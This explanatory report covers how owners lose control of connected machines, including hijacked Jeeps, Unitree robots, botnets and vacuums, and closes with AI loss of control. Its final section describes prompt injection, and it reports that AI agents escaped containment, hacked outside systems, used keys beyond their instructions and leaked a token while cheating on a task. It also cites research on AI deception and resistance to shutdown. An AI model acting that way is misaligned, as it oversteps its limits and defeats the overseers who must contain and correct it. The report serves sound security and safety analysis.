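The Cherokee's touchscreen radio had a mobile data connection, and it was wired to both of the car's internal networks, including the one that serves the brakes, steering and engine. Getting from one to the other still took several steps:

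1. The maker had accidentally left a communications port open on the radio. It accepted commands from anyone who could reach it over the mobile network of the US carrier Sprint.
2. The researchers used the port to run their own code on the radio's main computer. This gave them the music, the display and the air conditioning, but not the driving systems.
3. A second chip in the radio handled messages to the rest of the car. They replaced its firmware with an altered version.
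4. The altered chip sent messages that the car's other computers obeyed.

The last step worked because the Cherokee could already park itself, steer to stay in its lane and brake for a car in front, so its steering and brakes accepted electronic commands. An older car without these features would have given an attacker fewer ways to control it.

According to CERT/CC, safety systems in the affected cars made this type of attack harder but did not completely prevent it.

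### The network block and the recall

The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, had known about the open port for a year and a half. FCA US (2015), its American arm, told the regulator that an outside security test had found the port in January 2014. The company put improved software in new cars from that July, but did not decide to offer free updates to owners of older cars until 14 July 2015. The next day it told the regulator that it would write to customers. Wired published its article on 21 July, and two days later the company announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. The publicity probably explains why it moved to a recall, since it already knew about the flaw.

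Sprint closed the port nationwide the same day as the recall, after a one-day test in a single market. Drivers did not have to do anything and lost no services. The block stopped long-range attacks without changing the software in the cars, but Auto Recalls for Consumers warned that it might not cover every vehicle and did not block other ways into the cars.

Fixing the software took longer because owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, tracks the recall's progress.

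| Report date | Vehicles dealt with | Share of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| 29 January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| 20 July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| 21 October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| 19 July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

The count includes vehicles that needed no repair when a dealer inspected them, so somewhat fewer vehicles got new software. Of the 19,220 vehicles still missing from the count in 2017, about 4,900 had been scrapped, stolen or exported, or had owners the company could not reach.

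Fiat Chrysler's recall went far better than Xiongmai's camera recall, which apparently never happened. Fiat Chrysler had dealers who could do the work, it could write to nearly all its customers, and a regulator collected the recall figures every quarter.

The company still denied any fault in the cars, saying in a statement carried by Work Truck that "no defect has been found" and that the hack had required "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle". Miller and Valasek did need a Jeep of their own to study, but they designed the finished attack for unmodified cars, so that requirement gave other owners little protection.

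NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's investigation, found no confirmed case of a criminal using the flaw. It reviewed 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the Wired article. Most concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning. Three drivers reported stalled engines and one reported sudden acceleration, but none described the steering and braking effects from the demonstration. The complaints also show that drivers had no practical way to tell whether a hacker or a faulty part had caused a problem such as a stalled engine.

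### Unitree's shared keys

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a way to take over four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first known major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), notes that the four models share firmware, which is why one flaw affected them all.

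The weakness was in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a robot to their Wi-Fi. Unitree's robots accepted only encrypted messages, but every unit used the same keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could send messages that all the others would accept. Shared factory passwords had exposed cameras and routers to botnets in much the same way. The robots also did not check the Wi-Fi name or password they received, so an attacker could send a command in place of either one and the robot would run it with root access.

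An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, but the flaw was wormable because a hijacked robot could use its own Bluetooth to attack another. Makris and Finisterre's published attack only restarted the robot. Makris said a more ambitious attacker could hide malware in the start-up routine and prevent the owner from installing new firmware. That owner would lose sole command of the robot and could not restore trusted software.

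The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and by July the company had stopped answering. Makris also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no reply. Nine days after publication, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Until then, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. But he told IEEE Spectrum that they would need to hack the robots to secure them properly.

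Makris had already found a backdoor in an older model, the Go1. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports Unitree's claim that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside remote-access service that the Go1 used, altered data and gained control. It is unclear from the reported statement whether criminals had targeted the robots' owners or Unitree was describing security research as a crime.

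### What the G1 sent without asking

The G1 also reported to its maker. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of the robot's traffic in September 2025. It connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected by itself after any interruption. Every 300 seconds it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes, covering:

- the battery's voltage, current and temperature
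- the robot's orientation, and the force and temperature at every joint
- which services were running, including those for voice and vision
- processor, memory and storage use

The robot sent this without notifying its operator or asking for consent, which the researchers argue breaks European privacy law.

It is less certain whether the G1 also sent sound and pictures. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmitted. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre describe cameras and microphones that could feed such a stream, but acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that anyone used them for surveillance. They also give a data rate of about one megabit per second to one server, thousands of times what the small reports would need. The robot could have been sending something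 else, or the figure could describe short bursts.

Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and go online only if the user allows it. It said connected robots send basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The reports that researchers captured broadly fit that description, although the researchers say the servers are within reach of Chinese law. Owners who agreed to go online were not told that their robots would send reports every five minutes. Unitree promised to improve how it asks for permission.

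Despite this, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other commercial robots may be even less secure.

### More flaws in 2026

Disclosures continued after Unitree's 2025 update. In February 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, reported that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update that the robot would still accept. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company was selling. Nobody had publicly shown how to deliver such an update through the normal process, but owners had less reason to trust the update system, which was the only way to repair their robots.

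Another flaw, in the Go2, let an attacker link hidden code to a button on the handheld controller. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), the code runs with root access when someone presses the button, and the link survives a restart. An owner who pressed the button would run the attacker's code without knowing it.

In May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described a demonstration in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password setting. This is the same kind of mistake as in 2025. The robot may never have received the update, so the demonstration is poor evidence that the fix failed, but it does suggest that vulnerable robots were still in use.

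In the most serious disclosure, on 27 August, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access on the G1 EDU, the version of the robot for developers and universities. One required a connection to the robot's network and exploited its chatbot, which accepted uploaded files without proper checks.

The other attack began over Bluetooth. It required a secret key unique to each robot, an improvement on keys shared by every unit. Anyone nearby could ask the robot for an encrypted copy of its key, but only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The service did so for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme exploited another unchecked input in the Wi-Fi set-up and gained control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. He showed that one G1 could infect another, though he tested only two robots in one room.

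Unitree handled this report much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company paid Laflamme $5,000 and added the missing ownership check before he published. The check blocked his exact method but left the flaws in the robot, which someone who already had the key could still exploit.

Owners of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot know which firmware version to install, but they have only the maker's word that it fixes the flaws. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. When the flaws became public, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify that any released version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a 4 December article on a small news site, cites Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version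 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not checked it himself.

On 24 October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw in the Go2 that lets an attacker run commands on the robot, and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. No one was known to have exploited it.

Slow or uncertain fixes are common in robotics. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of robot flaws in December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., about half of the robot entries (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. Attackers could use about two thirds of the robot flaws over a network without logging in.

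### Robot vacuums

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that October. A robot vacuum is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can carry a camera and a microphone from room to room.

A flaw in Shark's vacuums could have exposed far more homes. Each vacuum held a digital certificate that identified it to Shark's cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use the certificate from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same region of the service. He bought two vacuums to test this and used the first one's certificate to take control of the second. On models with the right hardware, he could also access the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

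Over 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of the machines sent a reply associated with the command feature. He counted these machines but did not take them over. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

### Reaching every machine

Fiat Chrysler and Unitree both found that the fastest fix was outside the machine. Sprint's block protected cars whose drivers never heard of the recall, and Unitree's ownership check protected robots that nobody had updated. SharkNinja's repair worked the same way. Such a fix works only if the attack passes through something the maker or a partner controls. Sprint could not stop an attacker who had other access to the car, and the 2025 attack did not pass through Unitree's servers because it went straight from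 one Bluetooth device to another.

Unitree's robots should be easier to update than the Jeeps were, because the company advertises continuous updates over the internet, whereas Jeep owners needed a USB drive or an appointment. But Unitree also says its robots work offline by default, and a robot can't download an update while it is offline. Isolating a vulnerable robot, as owners are advised to do, can also prevent it from getting the update that would fix it.

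The larger difference is that outsiders can check less about Unitree's fix than about Fiat Chrysler's. Fiat Chrysler had to report how many cars it had fixed, and the regulator's investigators examined whether the fix worked. Unitree has not published a comparable figure, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of its robots have the 2025 update. A police force or university that bought a few robots has to check each one for the update.

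### What stopping a moving machine guarantees

The owner of a hijacked camera can unplug it, but the effect of cutting power to a moving machine depends on how it stays upright. In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) points out that a wheeled robot can usually stop where it is. A four-legged robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on a staircase and fall. A drone that loses control will probably crash. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources tested four-legged robots directly, so the exact timings are less certain than the general differences between these machines.

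A moving robot can carry enough energy to hurt someone. Its energy equals ½ × mass × speed², so a 50 kg robot at 3 metres per second carries ½ × 50 × 3² = 225 joules, about the same as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A falling robot can be nearly as dangerous. The G1 weighs about 41 kg and releases roughly 200 joules if its centre of mass drops by half a metre. Stopping a walking robot beside a child may therefore also be dangerous, because the robot could fall on the child.

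An emergency stop sent over the network can also fail to reach the robot, because it relies on the same software and connection that the intruder may control. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., researchers found that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it and send commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control. Spain's cybersecurity agency had received no report of a fix.

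A switch that physically cuts power to the motors works without the software, so malware cannot override it, but somebody has to get close enough to press it. If the switch leaves the robot's computer running, the intruder may still have access to the cameras, the microphones and the owner's network. Drivers may also be unable to stop a car with the brake pedal, because the brakes were among the systems that Miller and Valasek could affect.

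Some robots have software meant to prevent collisions whatever commands other programs send. An intruder with root access could switch this protection off, as Laflamme warned about the G1. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, showed that an attacker may not need to break in. They studied safety filters, programs that check each movement and alter it if it would bring the robot too close to something. In their attack, an ordinary user adds a legitimate errand to the robot's list. The errand leaves the robot in an awkward position, and when the robot resumes its original task, the filter can no longer find a safe way out.

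The attack works because the tested filters check only the next movement, and because their guarantees depend on settings that suit one room and task but not another. It succeeded against all seven filters, both in simulation and on a real G1. It depends on the robot accepting errands from several people and fitting new ones in among the old, as a hospital or restaurant robot might.

Only an empty battery is certain to stop a robot, whatever its software does. The robot will eventually stand still or fall over, but the intruder can use it until then. A robot vacuum may also drive back to its charger before the battery runs out. The Galaxy 15 satellite worked normally again after losing power, but a Go2 with hidden code attached to a controller button would still have that code when its owner recharged it.

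## What the cases share and where they differ

The Galaxy 15 satellite recovered when its battery ran flat. Most other owners needed somebody else to act, such as the police, the maker or an internet provider. The table compares the main cases, with the four powers shortened to "command" (which includes refusing other people's commands), "see", "restore" and "stop". Some entries are judgement calls. For example, the KA-SAT row does not count the power to restore as lost, because a customer could have repaired the modem with a factory reset.

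| Case | Who gained control | Powers lost | Machines | What ended the loss | How long it took | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 15 (2010) | Nobody | All four | 1 | Battery ran flat, command unit reset | Over 8 months | Accounts of the cause differ |
| Conficker (2008) | Its authors, then nobody | Command, see, restore | Millions | Owners cleaned or replaced each computer | Infections halved every 77 weeks | Nearly a million left after six years |
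| Mirai (2016) | Its creators, then anyone with the code | Command, see | About 600,000 at the peak | Restart, plus a new password or an update | Median of 1 to 3 days for Dutch households | Descendants still spreading |
| Mozi (2019) | Its authors, then nobody | Command, see; restore on some routers | 160,000 a day at the peak | Kill switch, for some devices | About 4 years | Who sent the kill switch; 12,500 infections a day in 2025 |
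| PlugX (about 2020) | Chinese state-backed hackers, then nobody | Command, see | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | Delete command from police | Up to about 5 years | Infected USB sticks; computers not cleaned |
| KV botnet (to 2024) | Volt Typhoon | Command, see | Hundreds in the US | Delete command from the FBI | Not public | Routers with no more updates |
| Barracuda gateways (2022–23) | Chinese spies | Command, see, restore | Roughly 550 | New gateways | Nearly 8 months until the advice to replace | Whether cleaning was possible |
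| KA-SAT modems (2022) | Attacker in the provider's network | Command | Tens of thousands | Remote updates, new modems | More than 5 weeks | When the last customer reconnected |
| Windstream routers (2023) | Probably an attacker | Command, restore | Hundreds of thousands | New routers | Not public | Who did it, how and why |
| Polish wind and solar farms (2025) | Russia's FSB, according to Britain and the EU | Command, see; restore on the worst-damaged devices | At least 30 sites | Repair or replacement | Not public | How the attackers got into the firewalls |
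| Smaller Polish heating plant (2025) | The same attackers | Command | 1 plant | Factory reset and backups | Short, exact time not public | How they got into a wind farm's router |
| Android TV boxes (2026) | The maker, according to Google, and its paying customers | Command, see, restore | More than 1.3 million | Google shut down the servers | Probably years | Backdoor still in the firmware |
| Jeep and related cars (2015) | Researchers | Command, see, stop | 1 in the demonstration, 1.4 million recalled | Network block, new software | Days for the block, 2 years to reach 98.6% of cars | About 19,000 cars in 2017 |
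| Unitree robots (2025–26) | Researchers | Potentially all four | Not public | Updates, a check on the maker's servers | Months | How many robots have the fixes |

### Common causes

Many of the hijackings relied on passwords or keys that many machines shared. Mirai spread using 62 factory logins, the Polish attackers used default credentials at one farm after another, and Unitree gave every robot the same Bluetooth keys. In an alert on the Polish attack, carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, the US government warned that the problem of default credentials is not limited to particular vendors and told operators to make installers and suppliers enforce password changes.

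Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many digital photo frames and unofficial TV boxes use a handful of circuit boards with no discernible login protection. Someone on the same network could probably take over several of these devices with a single command. A stored password can be as bad as a shared one. CERT Polska found that the firewall at the large Polish heating plant held login details for other computers, so an intruder who got into certain firewall accounts could open those computers without another password.

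Shared credentials do not explain everything. The spies got into Barracuda's gateways through an unknown flaw, and PlugX travelled on USB sticks.

In other cases a safeguard existed but was not in use. Microsoft had patched the flaw that Conficker exploited before the worm appeared, but many owners had not installed the patch. The Polish farms had firewalls with no second login factor and controllers with the signature check turned off. Owners or installers had to take an extra step to use each of these safeguards. Fiat Chrysler put safer software in its new cars a year before it decided to offer the same software to existing owners.

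How soon owners noticed a problem depended mostly on whether the machine still worked. Windstream's customers soon called for help when their machines stopped working, while Barracuda's customers didn't notice that spies had access to their email for seven months. Even when a failure is obvious, owners can mistake its cause, as the smaller Polish plant did when it blamed its contractors. Someone watching network traffic from outside the machine usually discovered the hijacking.

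Some products also outlasted their support. The KV routers still worked, but their makers no longer fixed them. The Japanese check-up service tells owners of such devices to replace them, which is harder than restarting them. *Am I Infected?* reports that 75 of the 151 users with vulnerable devices who came back for a second check had improved matters. The share was much higher among users with infections, probably in part because a restart can clear some infections, whereas a vulnerable device needs an update, a new setting or a replacement.

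Finally, owners often had to deliver the repair through the machine that needed it. QSnatch and Conficker both interfered with updates, and KA-SAT's disabled modems could not receive a fix over the link they had lost. Repairs that worked tended to take another route, such as Sprint's block on its own network, a backup loaded after a factory reset, or new hardware.

### Who pays for weak security

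Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

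Anderson argues that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer if it fails. In *The Threat*, he describes this as a case where "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

Botnets harm outsiders, which economists call an externality; pollution is the usual example. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers attacking Amazon. Schneier on Security's *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (2016) applies the same reasoning to the cameras and recorders that Mirai used to attack the Krebs on Security blog. The owners' cheap devices still worked, and the sellers had moved on to newer models.

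Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that that attack cost the owners of 24,000 devices about $324,000 in extra bandwidth and electricity (Krebs on Security, 2018). That is $13.50 per device, which few owners would notice and which would not justify buying a new camera. The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to rent part of the botnet. The estimate depends on assumptions about usage and prices, but the true cost would have to be much higher before a typical owner had a financial reason to act.

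The incentives were different in some other cases. Barracuda's customers lost their own email, so they had good reason to want a secure gateway. The Polish farms fall in between, because their owners had equipment to repair but the farms kept generating electricity. The TV boxes are the extreme case, because Google says the maker earned money from the backdoor. In a survey of security economics, Anderson and Moore discuss such conflicts between the interests of a machine's owner and those of its designer.

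Makers also have reasons to hurry. Anderson argued that in markets where early success brings more customers, it is rational to sell a product quickly and fix its security a few versions later. Software companies often did fix it later, but a company that sells cheap cameras may improve security only in its next model, leaving the cameras already in people's homes insecure.

### Why buyers cannot reward secure products

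If buyers could recognise a secure camera, some would pay extra for it. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of a used car market to show what happens when they can't:

1. There are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers don't.
2. A buyer who assumes an even chance of either will offer the average, $2,000.
3. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer.
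4. Buyers realise this, and the price falls to $1,000.

In this model, a maker that spends more on security is like the seller with a good car. The model fits connected devices imperfectly because it assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. *Security Update Labels* (2019) suggests that even manufacturers may not fully know how secure their products are. That seems likely for companies that put their brand on somebody else's hardware, as Xiongmai's customers did. This leaves buyers worse off, since there may be nobody who can tell them how secure a device is.

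More recent evidence supports the idea that buyers lack basic information. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting*, a study by staff at the US consumer protection agency, examined manufacturers' web pages for 184 connected products. For nearly 89% of the products, manufacturers did not state how long they would provide software updates, so buyers could not tell from those pages when support would end or compare products by length of support.

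Owning the device does not help much either. Van Harten and colleagues told participants that some security settings might not exist on the devices they were testing, but in 168 attempts, no participant concluded that a setting did not apply. Instead, they changed settings that looked similar or blamed themselves. Van Harten and colleagues argue that only manufacturers can say which settings exist, and that it would be better to use secure defaults so that owners don't have to configure these settings at all.

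Independent testing is the usual remedy, and its reliability depends partly on the tester's incentives. Anderson compares an older American scheme, in which the government tested products it intended to rely on, with later ones in which manufacturers hired the testers and so had a reason to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Google had a stronger interest in keeping its Android tests honest, but Videostrong still passed them by loading the backdoor afterward.

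Several policies could shift the cost of attacks. Varian proposed charging network operators for attacks that come from their networks, so that operators would supply protection or press customers to install it. Çetin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after their quarantine trial. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (2019) models a regulator with two tools, a minimum security standard for makers and fines for owners whose hacked devices join attacks. Both tools can raise the price of devices or discourage people from buying them, so the goal is to find the combination that reduces harm the most while leaving the seller a given profit.

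In light of these cases, fines on owners seem a weaker tool than standards for makers. Fines depend on owners being able to act, and the owner of a camera with a fixed password can only unplug it. A standard would apply to the makers, who chose the password.

Cars show how much an existing regulator can help. Fiat Chrysler had a safety regulator checking its recall, which Xiongmai did not. *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, a study for the European Commission, notes that the EU already regulates the safety of vehicles, medical devices and toys, and that many safety regulators will now have to think about security.

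### Thirty sites and one password

Using the same password everywhere saves an installer time, but it makes a company more likely to lose many sites at once. The average loss may not reflect this risk. Suppose a company runs 30 sites, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. The expected loss is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 sites, whether or not the sites share a password.

| | Sites fail independently | One password opens every site |
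|---|---|---|
| Expected sites lost | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of losing none | 55% | 98% |
| Chance of losing three or more | 2.2% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 30 | About 1 in 10^51 | 2% |

If the sites are independent, the chance of losing all of them is 0.02 to the power of 30, which is too small to matter. If they share a password, the chance of losing all of them is the chance that an attacker gets that password, which is 2%. In a bad year of the kind that happens about once in 50 years, the first company loses about three sites, while the second loses all 30.

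The company with the shared password will also have a better record most of the time. It has a 98% chance of losing no sites in a given year, compared with 55% for the other company. Its managers could easily take this as evidence that their security is good.

This comparison understates the danger of a shared password, because it keeps the overall risk at 2%. If each site independently has a 2% chance of revealing the password to an attacker, the chance of losing all 30 sites is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The expected loss rises from 0.6 sites to 13.6.

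The 2% is invented for the example, and real sites are never fully independent. The Polish farms all had firewalls from the same maker, so different passwords would not have protected them from a flaw in those firewalls. But behind the firewalls, the display computers with a different password survived, so varying the passwords had turned one large risk into several smaller ones.

### Where the cases differ

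An active opponent makes a machine harder to clean. Barracuda sent out removal software, and the spies changed their malware within about a day. Nobody changed Conficker after its creators abandoned it, yet it lasted far longer than the Barracuda break-in, largely because few people had much reason to clean it up.

Destroyed machines got attention faster than hijacked ones. KA-SAT and Windstream customers could not get online, so their providers had to send new equipment or risk losing the customers. This fits Anderson's argument, because the companies that could fix the problem were also paying for it.

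Expertise helped less than one might expect. Barracuda's customers included government agencies, and in the Dutch trial business customers cleaned up more slowly than households. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant recovered quickly because they had backups as well as skill. Households did best when someone else could act for them, as Deutsche Telekom did for its customers' routers.

Some of the replaced machines could have been repaired. Viasat, for example, replaced modems that a reset would have fixed. Owners of Videostrong's TV boxes have had less help. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) reports that by 8 November Google had published no removal steps for boxes already sold.

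There are only about a dozen cases here, and they differ in several ways at once, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of any one difference.

### How common are these losses?

News reports and investigations cover failures. They leave out routers that install their updates and cameras that reject a stranger's password. A list of failures is therefore little help in estimating how often owners lose control.

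The counts can be compared with the total number of devices in use. Ericsson, the network equipment company, estimates 22.3 billion connections in 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion in 2031. The research firm IoT Analytics, cited by Salivio (2026) in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy*, counted 21.1 billion devices at the end of 2025. TechInsights' *Global Connected and IoT Device Installed Base Forecast 2018–2028* gives a higher figure, 32 billion at the end of 2023, but appears to use a broader definition that includes mobile computers.

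The 1.3 million TV boxes are about 1 in 17,000 of the connected devices in Ericsson's total. Adding the 10 million other devices that Google expected its takedown to cut off from criminals raises the share to about 1 in 2,000. Even if the real number of hijacked devices were ten times higher, 99.5% of connected devices would be unaffected.

Those ratios probably understate the risk to an ordinary home device. Many of the billions of connections belong to devices that strangers on the internet cannot reach directly, unlike a camera that anyone can try to log in to. The Japanese service *Am I Infected?* provides a more direct measure. It found malware for 0.15% of users, or about 1 in 670, vulnerable devices for another 0.36%, and no problem for 99%. These are rates per user, not per device, and the users had chosen to be checked.

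The service also missed some infections. It looked for devices that had recently contacted its decoys or unused internet addresses, which catches malware that is trying to spread but could miss a TV box that quietly relays strangers' traffic.

These losses are also uneven, which an average across all devices does not show. The break-in at Barracuda affected about 5% of active gateways, and the Windstream outage affected perhaps 16% of the company's consumer broadband customers. Most owners will never have this problem, but those who share a maker, a provider or a password can all have it on the same day.

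Failures can also go unreported, as the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant almost did. Security companies discovered many of these cases, and they have a commercial reason to publicise the dramatic ones but less reason to check whether owners recovered.

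## What the record says about keeping control of AI

People often assume that whoever owns a machine can always stop it or take it back. The cases from Galaxy 15 to Unitree's robots disprove "always", even if such losses affect only a small share of connected devices. What this means for AI depends on which of three arguments someone draws from it:

- Owning a machine does not guarantee control of it.
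- AI systems run on the same insecure machines as other software, so people can hijack them.
- Software that has spread over many machines is hard to remove, and this would also be true of an AI system acting against its owners.

These claims can be true or false independently of each other. Criminals could steal an AI system that had never disobeyed anyone, and an AI system could act against its owner on a network that no outsider had broken into.

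### Owning an AI model

The cases strongly support the claim that owning a machine does not guarantee control of it, which one real case is enough to show. News coverage favours failures, so it is hard to say how often owners lose control. Some owners who lost control, such as Viasat's customers and the buyers of Videostrong's TV boxes, had done nothing careless.

An AI company's main possession is a file containing its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public message board as a torrent, which lets people share a file directly between their computers. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recall those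 that people had already downloaded.

After the leak, Meta could still run, study, replace or switch off LLaMA on its own computers, but it could no longer decide who else used the model or for what. Restarting, changing a password or reinstalling software could not fix this, because those remedies only work on machines the owner can reach. The leak probably did little harm, since Meta itself published the weights of the next version that July. But a company that leaked a more dangerous model would be just as unable to get it back. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to strengthen the protection of model weights.

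### People hijacking AI systems

AI models run on servers, and the people who operate those servers depend on passwords, updates and firewalls like everyone else. The cases are strong evidence that people can hijack such machines, but less direct evidence about AI, because hardly any of the hijacked machines ran a modern AI system. The main exception is Unitree's G1 EDU robot, which a researcher could take over through its chatbot.

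AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, also have a weakness that cameras and routers lack. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner, so the attacker doesn't need a password. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) calls agent security "fairly straightforward and well understood" apart from this problem. He recommends running every agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so that a hijacked agent can do little damage.

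Agents can also mishandle passwords and keys. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token, a kind of digital key, in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematics task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Other OpenAI agents found developer keys online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau. No one told these agents to leak a key or use someone else's, whereas Mirai's creators had to collect factory passwords and program the malware to try them.

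### AI systems acting on their own

People took control of the machines in almost every case, so the cases are probably weak evidence about whether AI would turn against its owners. Spies broke into Barracuda's gateways, and Google says a manufacturer ran the TV box backdoor. Conficker and Mozi kept going with nobody in charge, but they only followed their original programming. The hijacked devices are no evidence that software might itself choose to do something its owner had forbidden, so any such evidence has to come from AI.

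The most serious of several incidents that AI companies reported in 2026 began in July, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI, which later called the episode a "warning shot", began treating it as a security incident on 5 July, a day after an internal service that the model had been misusing became unstable and stopped.

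On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. In its safety case, the argument for why the training run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, and monitoring did catch this one.

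Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) also reports a claim by Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this claim.

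Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has had similar trouble. TechSpot reports its admission that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Nobody had hijacked these systems, so an AI company can lose control of what its model does without an intruder. The incidents are weaker evidence that AI will turn against its owners, because the September agent broke a rule while trying to complete its assigned task, and OpenAI stopped it by hand. An agent that resisted its owner's attempts to stop it would be a different problem. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) cites research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown, and sees this as a reason to prepare for loss of control as well as try to prevent it.

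Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies involved, but two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations of the July break-in. Disclosure was slower in Australia, where an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site in June but the authorities did not hear about it until September.

If an AI system acts without a person behind it, there is also nobody to arrest. Convicting Mirai's creators did little to stop the copies already circulating, but arresting Mozi's creators may have led to the kill switch. Rohlf argues that the threat of arrest would probably not deter an AI agent, and that this is a reason to rely less on law enforcement to prevent cybercrime.

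### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He responded with *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that describes six properties that make a system hard to shut down. Its examples include pandemics, large banks and ant colonies, but hijacked machines have the same properties.

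| Property | Why it makes a shutdown harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | Mirai infected 11,000 devices in ten minutes |
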